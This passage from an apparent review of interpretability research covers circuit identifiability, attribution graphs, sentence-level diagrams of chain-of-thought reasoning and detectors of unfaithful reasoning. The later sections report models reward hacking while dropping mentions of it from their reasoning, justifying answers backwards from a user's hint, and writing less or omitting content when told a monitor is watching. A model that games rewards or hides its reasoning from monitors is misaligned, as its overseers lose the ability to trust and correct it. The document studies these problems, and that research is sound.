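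The researchers compared the graphs with the effects of removing features from the original model for a fixed set of 30 targets. The Spearman correlation was 0.66 for smaller graphs and 0.69 for larger ones, close to Ameisen and colleagues' 0.72. Tripling the computation for each graph doubled its size but improved the correlation only slightly.

The 86 targets came from an exploratory search for case studies, so they are not a random sample. Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They say they kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded.

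Across 20 targets, the text stream supplied 90% of the influence in the graphs at the first step but only 5% at the last. The researchers therefore hypothesized that text features matter early and hardly at all late. To test this, they suppressed text features for "cat" on 12 prompts, with three images per prompt, and people judged the results without knowing which intervention had produced them. Suppression in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the images, while suppression in the last two steps removed it from none. The features and strength were the same in both cases, so the strength of the suppression alone cannot explain the difference.

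An experiment on reflections also controlled for the strength of suppression. Suppressing the most influential source in a graph often weakened or removed the reflection. Suppressing two features with only about 1% as much direct influence, at the same strength, left all 85 test images unchanged.

A third experiment shows why successful steering does not confirm every arrow. FLUX tends to make stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white ones. Mazur and colleagues suppressed its "red" feature together with three others, chosen either from the attribution graph or because they tended to be active at the same time as "red". Both methods set the features to −80 times their normal values. On eight prompts about objects in unusual colours, suppressing the features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82% of images, and suppressing those chosen by co-activity did so in 77%,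 a difference that was not statistically significant. The graph-based method destroyed the object in 14% of images, compared with 22% for the other method. Most of the success in changing the colour therefore did not depend on knowing the arrows, although the graph helped to find features that left the object intact.

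## Can several different circuits explain the same behaviour?

If several conflicting explanations pass the same tests, passing them doesn't show which one is right. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. The paper examines whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

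### Explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in the two ways researchers normally do.

One way is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had 536 valid readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

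There are so many because reading a neuron as a gate means choosing a cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has these activations:

| Inputs | Activation |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9 |
| 1, 1 | 1.5 |

If activations above 0.2 count as 1, the neuron computes OR. With a cut-off of 0.6 it copies the first input, and with a cut-off of 1.2 it computes AND. The activations alone give no reason to prefer one of these readings over the others.

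The other way is to propose an algorithm first and look for its intermediate steps in the network. The test is stricter here, because the researcher uses activation patching where an intermediate value is supposed to be and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

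Two algorithms of the kind they considered show how such explanations conflict:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm uses the third and fourth columns, which are identical for the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0, so after that step it has lost the information about which input was 1. The second algorithm uses the fifth and sixth columns, which keep that information. The two algorithms always give the same output, but their diagrams would show different intermediate steps in the network's computation.

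Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for algorithm-first explanations rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the numbers, but choosing the simplest explanation still did not narrow them to one.

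They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so if the whole network has any valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

Researchers can compare explanations of a network with two binary inputs on only four cases. A language model's circuit has to work on many varied prompts, which could rule out more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

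### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for alternative circuits for the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". Their method learns which edges to keep. It rewards circuits that give the right answer with few edges, and requires the edges outside the circuit to do badly on their own. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges.

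The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the researchers found pairs with accuracies above 90% and overlaps between 5% and 11%. The paired circuits overlapped more in their heads and MLPs than in their edges, so they differed mainly in how these parts were connected.

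When Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times on the names task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Without the penalty, 20 edges out of 6,560 appeared in every circuit, so the penalty was not the main cause of the variation.

Their test is strict in that it sets everything outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit can't rely on information from the rest of the model. But the scoring is lenient, because a prompt counts as correct whenever the right name scores higher than the wrong one, even if the gap is very different from the full model's. Chen and colleagues also argue that their circuits are not backups, because both are active when the model runs normally. Running each circuit alone shows what it can do, but doesn't measure how much it contributes in the full model.

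One of their circuits has only three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It still chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of whichever name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head's query and key inputs are zero, so it should attend equally to every position. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If that is how the circuit works, it skips most of the steps Wang and colleagues traced.

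Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When they barred all three edges from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole task, and they succeeded only after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a unique circuit than against a shared core.

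### An existence theorem

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why faithful circuits with little overlap should exist:

1. Treat a circuit's effect on the model's scores as the sum of separate contributions from its edges.
2. Divide the possible totals into small bins.
3. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same bin and so have nearly the same effect. If one bin holds enough circuits, some pair in it must have few edges in common.
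4. If the model's preferred answer leads by a large enough margin, small differences in the scores don't change the answer.

For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10 edges from 20. If each edge adds between −1 and 1 to a single score, each circuit's total lies between −10 and 10. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, the total has only 201 possible values, so at least 920 circuits must have the same rounded total.

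The argument depends on strong assumptions. Step 1 assumes that edges interact little, if at all, even though isolating a small circuit removes most of the network. Step 3 shows only that two circuits match *each other*, and two circuits that both give wrong answers could also share a bin. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the circuits stay close to the full model.

The number of bins also grows exponentially with the number of scores the circuits have to match. There is one score for each relevant logit on each prompt. In the example, two scores give 40,401 bins, but three give more than 8 million, far more than the number of circuits. GPT-2 small has 156 edges as the proof counts them, so it has fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. Even with ten bins per score, 47 scores would be enough to remove the guarantee. The theorem explains how rival circuits could arise, but the evidence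 that GPT-2 small has them comes from the experiments.

### Neurons that can replace each other

The question of uniqueness also applies to small groups of neurons. In an example from Cammarata's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B was asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba", the main character. Yavuz studied how much of such a group is necessary, using similar two-step questions and smaller models from three families.

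For each question, he selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The smallest subset that switched the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each switched the answer.

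Such alternatives were more common when the right answer had only a small lead. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where it had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it had led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. It would make sense if each neuron shifts the output slightly in the same direction, because a few small shifts are enough to overturn a small lead. Consistent with this, the summed effects of single neurons predicted most of the variation between subsets. These subsets therefore look more like parts of one distributed mechanism than like rival mechanisms.

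The kind of intervention used to test a circuit can matter more than the number of alternative circuits. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, described earlier, zeroing 12 neurons weakened the right answer, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions did not. The group had passed several other checks: its neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing them also weakened the right answer on rephrased and new questions. For 8 of the 10 questions, the group contained separate subsets that each produced at least half the effect. A researcher who used only zeroing could have mistaken many sets of neurons for explanations of how the model recalls Paris.

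On the two-step questions, patching a group with values from an unrelated two-step question removed 85–92% of the right answer's lead in the median case. Part of the switch from "Scar" to "Simba" may therefore come from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

### What makes a circuit change

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of instability. For example, EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, can find a different circuit when researchers draw a new sample of the same kind of prompts. The paper traces part of this to the method's use of an average slope, which can be inaccurate if the activation changes unevenly between the corrupted and clean prompts.

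Suppose, as before, that the metric equals an activation up to a cap of 1, and that the activation rises from 0 to 3. This time it reaches 1 in the first fifth of the blend between the two prompts. The slope is 1 for that fifth and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 0.2 and EAP-IG gives a score of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each slope by the change that occurred at that slope:

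1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1

This is the true effect of corrupting the edge. The circuits their method found on different samples of prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

Arbitrary settings can also change which circuit a method finds. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which ACDC visits the attention heads within a layer, an order that has no meaning for the model. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them and 608 appeared in at least one.

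A stricter target also rules out many alternative circuits, though it still leaves more than one. When circuits found with a method called Edge Pruning had to match the model's whole output distribution on the names task, the two least similar overlapped by 34%. When they only had to favour the right name, the lowest overlap was 6%.

Better estimates can't remove the variation between circuits caused by wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them. The circuits clustered by template, the sentence pattern used to make each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, two groups of templates had circuits with almost no edges in common. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs when applied to another.

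People can phrase a task in countless ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for a task as people define it. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts on which the model uses the same circuit, but there is no principled way yet to identify those prompts. They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, and these still used different circuits for different prompt templates.

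Wu and colleagues are less concerned that faithfulness scores vary from prompt to prompt, because they attribute the extreme values mostly to the division problem described earlier.

### Conclusions that depend on the analyst

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often such choices would change a researcher's conclusions. He combined options from published code for finding and scoring circuits, including different types of ablation, metrics and prompts. This gave 15,840 ways to analyse the names task in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether most of it was in the early, middle or late layers.

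Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims about the circuit 73.2% of the time. The most common result, found in 41% of analyses, was a large circuit concentrated in the early layers, followed by a small circuit concentrated in the late layers, at 28%. The choice of metric had the most influence, but analyses that used the same metric still disagreed 59.4% of the time.

Much of the disagreement was about size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claims, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits compared the same way disagreed 38.2% of the time. The methods were therefore more consistent than chance, but they still placed the behaviour in different parts of the model in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

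His sample includes many circuits that few researchers would accept as explanations. A third of the sampled circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of the least accurate size gave the right name about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. The study also covers only one task in one small model. Its rates are therefore stronger evidence that analysts can reach opposite conclusions than of how often careful analysts would do so.

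### One computation, many subgraphs

Two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They built five sets of sequences from random words, four from separate frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and one from a mix. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

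The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency when compared only by their edges. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rarer words were larger. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (38.5% against 36.6% in the largest model). A researcher could have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

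To test what the differing edges did, Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges found for only one set of words to the core that all five sets shared. The added edges improved accuracy on the other sets 81–97% as much as on their own, which suggests they weren't specialised. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The models' internal activations were also interchangeable between sets. Most of the edges specific to one set seem to have been noise, because only 1–2% of them appeared in all three runs.

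These tests can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a token from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and using a memorised pairing. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their edges.

Researchers can miss such differences if they ablate whole components instead of single edges, because this keeps connections that the search rejected. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, keeping those connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly perfect.

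Their results are a good reason not to infer different mechanisms from low overlap alone. They may well explain the variation that Chen and colleagues got by reordering attention heads, and some of the variation between samples of prompts. But the study did not test differences between token positions or between features within a component.

It's less clear whether they explain Chen and colleagues' pair of circuits, which share 96 edges. The copying circuits had a substantial shared core, while only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits for the names task. Two circuits can be equally accurate whether or not they use the same intermediate steps, so accuracy can't settle the question. Swapping internal activations between the circuits would be a better test.

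The reply also doesn't cover changes of template, since every copying sequence had the same structure. It doesn't apply to the findings of Méloux and colleagues either, because they found conflicting algorithms for the same network, so the explanations disagree about the computation itself and not just about which edges carry it out.

Mahale argues that the reply doesn't apply to his circuits either, because they tended to get different prompts right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This is weak evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms, because kappa can be low for other reasons. Circuits that are close to guessing will agree only by chance, whatever their edges are. Good circuits can also have a low kappa. If two circuits are each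 right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of prompts, yet kappa is zero.

Even if Mahale's circuits share a mechanism, the claims drawn from them still conflict. One reader would conclude that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers, and another that it depends mainly on late ones. This conflict matters if a company has to file such a claim with a regulator.

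### What a certificate guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to guarantee that small changes to the data won't change a circuit. Their procedure works with any method for finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, and find a circuit using the rest.
2. Repeat this many times (they use 1,000 random deletions).
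3. Keep the parts that appear in nearly every circuit, certify as excluded the parts that almost never appear, and make no decision about the others.

The final circuit contains only the parts that the procedure keeps. For each part with a certified decision, the guarantee covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most *r* added, removed or replaced examples. It holds with 99.9% confidence, and *r* is the largest whole number for which

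pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

Here *p* is the probability of deleting an example, and τ is the share of runs that must agree. The formula works because random deletion often removes the changed examples, so the method runs on the same data as before. With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one changed example is missing from 60% of the runs, so it can affect at most 40% of them. A part that appeared in 95% of the runs would still appear in at least 55%, a majority. Two changed examples are both missing from only 36% of the runs, which is too few, so *r* is 1. With the same τ, a guarantee for 59 changes requires deleting 99% of the data in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

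The certified circuits were also smaller. On the names task in GPT-2 small, they needed 13% of the edges to reach perfect accuracy, compared with 30% for EAP-IG. In an image classifier's circuit for digital watches, the procedure kept neurons that responded to watch faces and removed those that responded to hands and wrists.

But stability does not imply faithfulness, since a method that returned the same ten edges for any dataset would get a perfect certificate. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate while the full model was 7% accurate. A faithful explanation of the model should reproduce its mistakes, though Anani and colleagues present this result as better generalisation. The score is also lenient because it tests each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%.

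The certificate doesn't guarantee that a circuit is unique either. It applies to one method with fixed settings, so a different metric or type of ablation could produce a different certified circuit. It also holds only when a limited number of examples change, so it wouldn't cover rewriting every prompt in a new template. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

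## Can a diagram of written reasoning steps show how a model decided?

A circuit or an attribution graph describes the computation behind one token. A model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens before it answers, each of which depends on all the earlier ones, so tracing every token becomes impractical. Diagrams of the chain of thought avoid this by drawing arrows between whole sentences.

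In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed several ways to measure those arrows. They studied DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers. They wanted maths problems that the model could get right or wrong, so they ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems and picked ten that it got right 25–75% of the time. For each of these they kept one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

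### Resampling a sentence

Earlier researchers often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and making it answer immediately. They treated a sentence as important if interrupting just after it produced different answers from interrupting just before it. This method undervalues early sentences. Suppose the model decides in sentence 10 to do a calculation that it completes in sentence 80. Interrupting after sentence 10 prevents the calculation, so the decision appears to have no effect.

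Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish instead. For each sentence, they:

1. generate 100 continuations that start just after the sentence and run to an answer
2. generate 100 more that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence in its place
3. ignore any of these in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one
4. compare the answers in the two sets, using the KL divergence

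The third step is necessary because a model that was about to write "let me check that" will often write the same thing in different words. Such a continuation still includes the check, so it doesn't show what would have happened without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of continuations with the sentence end in the answer 19 and 20% end in 20, while without it the shares are 40% and 60%. The sentence's importance is then

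0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 0.38

This number is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence led the model towards the right answer or away from it.

Arrows between sentences do have a sign. Bogdan and colleagues check how often a later sentence *j*, or a close paraphrase of it, turns up in each set:

arrow(i → j) = P(j appears, given i) − P(j appears, given a different sentence in place of i)

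If *j* appears in 70% of continuations with sentence *i* and 25% of those without it, the arrow has a weight of 0.45.

The two ways of scoring importance ranked sentences differently. Calculations scored highest with forced answers, while resampling gave the highest scores to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning "Wait". Bogdan and colleagues call these influential sentences thought anchors. Calculations scored lower with resampling, probably because an earlier plan had often made them inevitable.

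An answer can therefore depend on a calculation even when the sentence containing it has a low score. If the model would have reached the same result by another route, replacing the sentence doesn't change the answer, just as deleting one of two equal signals inside a network has no effect. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with such cases.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

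Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including any effect that passes through other sentences. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed and stopped every attention head in every layer from attending to one sentence. They then measured how much the model's prediction for each later token changed and averaged these changes within each later sentence.

Blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the researchers checked the results against resampling. The two sets of arrows were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 texts, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.20. The correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where most effects should be direct. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But with correlations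 this low, the strongest arrows will often differ between the two methods, which makes it hard to rely on any particular arrow.

Another measure uses "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads mostly attended to plans, doubts and checks, much as resampling would suggest, and removing them reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. But the attention a sentence received correlated at only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling, and it also depended on the sentence's position in the text.

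### Nineteen bits or twenty

One of the problems is to find how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model's initial estimate was 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three bits, so the correct answer is 19.

From sentence 6 to sentence 12, continuations became less and less likely to reach the right answer. The trend reversed sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer immediately at that point did not reveal this reversal.

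Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention and found a chain of dependencies among later sentences. Sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its answer of 20, affected sentence 43, where it notes that the decimal route gives 19. Sentence 43 affected sentence 65, where the model returns to the conflict between the two answers. Sentence 12 also directly affected sentence 66, which explains that leading zeros don't count.

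The diagram shows a model correcting itself, and measured effects support its arrows. But the researchers chose those arrows from the peaks in a large table of effects for a single text, and they call the structure tentative.

### Arrows inferred by reading

A language model can also read the text and list the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on, which takes much less computation than resampling. Bogdan and colleagues did this too, using GPT-4o, but their free online tool draws its diagrams from the resampling scores.

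The instructions to GPT-4o illustrate a weakness of inferred arrows. GPT-4o had to mark only clear dependencies, but also make sure that a path led from earlier sentences to the final answer. A labeller that follows the second instruction will connect the reasoning to the answer even if the model settled on the answer first and the written reasoning had no effect on it.

An arrow inferred from the text is a claim about which statements follow from which. A careful reader could draw the same arrows for a proof copied from a textbook. An arrow measured by resampling is instead a claim about what this model would have written if an earlier step had been different, which an experiment can show to be wrong.

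Researchers can also read more into measured arrows than the measurements support. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the analysis to logic problems whose premises contradict common knowledge. The most influential sentences usually recalled facts or expressed uncertainty. When instructed to acknowledge first that the premises were counterfactual, the models became more accurate, and plans and calculations became the most influential sentences. The paper presents this as strong evidence that recalled facts had been hindering the models. That explanation fits the results, but a change in which kinds of sentence are most influential doesn't show what happened inside the model as it wrote them.

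### A calculation that ran backwards

A chain of thought can influence the answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23423, rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the answer was therefore 5 × 0.8 = 4.

The written steps calculate forwards from the cosine to the answer. But the researchers' attribution graph for the step where Claude gave the cosine showed the model working backwards. It combined 4, the answer the user expected, with the 5 in the question to get 0.8, the cosine that would give that answer. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

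The model does not always do this. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out, the graph matched the written steps. When they asked about the cosine without suggesting an answer, Claude still wrote down a value, but they found no sign in the graph that it had calculated one.

A sentence diagram of the backwards case could pass the tests described so far. The step "the cosine is 0.8" probably did influence the next one, and a different value there would probably have changed the answer. But the diagram would leave out the hint that the model started from, because its nodes are sentences of the model's reasoning and the hint is in the user's question. A researcher who suspected the hint could add it as a node, change it to 3 and see whether the cosine became 0.6, though nothing in the written steps suggests that experiment.

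These are case studies of a small model from 2024, so they don't show how common the problem is. Bogdan and colleagues themselves warn that researchers cannot rely on written reasoning to match the model's internal reasoning. They cite several studies in support, including "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025).

### Comparing circuits with written steps

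If an attribution graph can expose one false account, a program might be able to make the same comparison for many. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built such a detector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tracing every token of a long text takes too much memory, so their method first looks for the tokens that matter:

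1. In each sentence, discard the tokens that the model was most certain about.
2. Replace each remaining token with an alternative and let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. Score the token by how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change.
3. Build an attribution graph from the last of the highest-scoring tokens, using only features at the selected tokens as sources.
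4. Compress each sentence's graph into a list of numbers with a small neural network.

This gives an "internal" description of every sentence. The "external" description is the average of the model's activations over the sentence's tokens at layer 15. The method then turns each set of descriptions into a diagram of the whole text, in which the arrow from sentence *i* to a later sentence *j* has the weight

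arrow(i → j) = (1 if j comes straight after i, otherwise 0) + λ · max(0, similarity of i and j)

where λ sets how much similarity counts. Finally, the program finds the best match between the two diagrams and measures the remaining distance. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

Shen and colleagues tested the detector on four sets of questions for which people had labelled chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. These are the shares of correct classifications, compared with those of a language model that judged the text and of the best test that altered the text or the answer options:

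| Questions | Circuit-guided detector | Language-model judge | Best alteration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69% | 53% | 58% |
| Common misconceptions | 78% | 61% | 68% |
| Algebra | 77% | 74% | 72% |
| Biology | 78% | 70% | 46% |

The detector did best on all four sets. It also used about half as much memory as an earlier circuit-based method, which ran out of memory on two of the sets. But its accuracy measures agreement with human annotators, because it learned from such labels to make the distance small for texts that people called faithful and large for the others. The annotators could not see the model's computation. They looked for signs that the model had justified an answer it had already chosen, or that the steps did not connect to the question or the answer. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, human judgement of an explanation cannot establish its faithfulness.

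Despite their name, the arrows represent only the order of the sentences and how similar their descriptions are. No experiment measured whether one sentence influenced another. The "external" diagram also comes from the model's activations, so the method compares two views of the model's internals more than it compares those internals with the text.

The detector carried over well between some subjects. When Shen and colleagues trained it on biology, it did about as well on logic as a detector trained on logic, on a score that counts both missed cases and false alarms. But when they trained it on algebra and tested it on another subject, or the reverse, it usually lost more than half of its performance. A more convincing test would use cases like the cosine problem, where researchers could change a hint to check independently whether the model had used it.

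### Training that removed the evidence

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google reported its analysis of a small training run, which it used to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google looked for signs of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

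| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. A sentence diagram of any of those 46 solutions would have no node for the shortcut.

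In a comparable run without visibility into the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the written reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at this and described the result as reassuring. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was already an exception. It controls its reasoning text better than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

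### Hard problems without written steps

A model may also need less text than it used to. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of how well people and programs can still monitor frontier models. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

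Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to research reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

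Some models seem to write their reasoning with a reader in mind. 凤凰网 reports that in one test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. It also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines where models get the ability to reason without writing and the ability to control their reasoning text. Models that predict text better after pretraining, the first stage of training, also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. Later reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects chain-of-thought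 monitoring to get harder as models improve.

If a model could not have solved a problem without writing out steps, the steps must have contributed something to its answer. If it could have, that reason for trusting the text no longer applies, though the model may still have used the steps. They may record how it reached the answer, or it may have composed them around an answer it already had, and only an experiment can tell which.

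### When a model has to write

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give the main argument for reading the text anyway. They argue that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough. They accept that the text is incomplete and that readers will miss some misbehaviour.

Each layer of the network can use only what earlier layers have produced, at the current token or at previous ones. A result that first appears in layer 40 is available to layer 41, but it can reach layer 1 only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step and takes at least one layer, a 48-layer model can do at most 48 steps before it has to write an intermediate result into the text.

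The problem about binary digits fits this account. The model's accuracy jumped when Bogdan and colleagues let it continue from sentence 13, but not when they made it answer immediately. The model had chosen a good plan but still needed to write out the conversion. A measured arrow from a step like that to the answer is informative because the model had no adequate way to reach the answer without writing out its reasoning.

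The argument shows that some information passes through the text, but not that the model uses the words the way a reader would understand them, or that it writes down everything that influenced it. In the cosine problem, Claude could have written every step it needed for the answer 4 without mentioning the user's hint, because dividing 4 by 5 takes very little computation.

How far the argument applies also depends on the model. For a maths problem that takes a good student half an hour, every model AISI had tested before GPT-6 Astra needed to write things down, which was a reason to trust its working, but that reason does not apply to GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning to carry out, though it sees no sign that the current trends will reverse by themselves.

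## Why do wrong diagrams look convincing, and which tests expose them?

Some methods produce sensible-looking explanations even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions. A scan measures thousands of small volumes of brain, and the analysis did not correct for the fact that about one in twenty will pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance.

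In the paper's AI counterpart, the researchers gave BERT, an early language model from Google, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of its activation patterns correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it doesn't explain the probe's success. A network with random weights still passes on information about its input words, and the probe itself can learn that "awful" is negative. A fair test therefore compares the probe's results with those from other random networks rather than with guessing. The researchers trained probes on the normal BERT and on 100 versions with random weights. Probes on every layer of the normal model did much better than guessing, but their results were not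 statistically distinguishable from those on the random versions at any layer.

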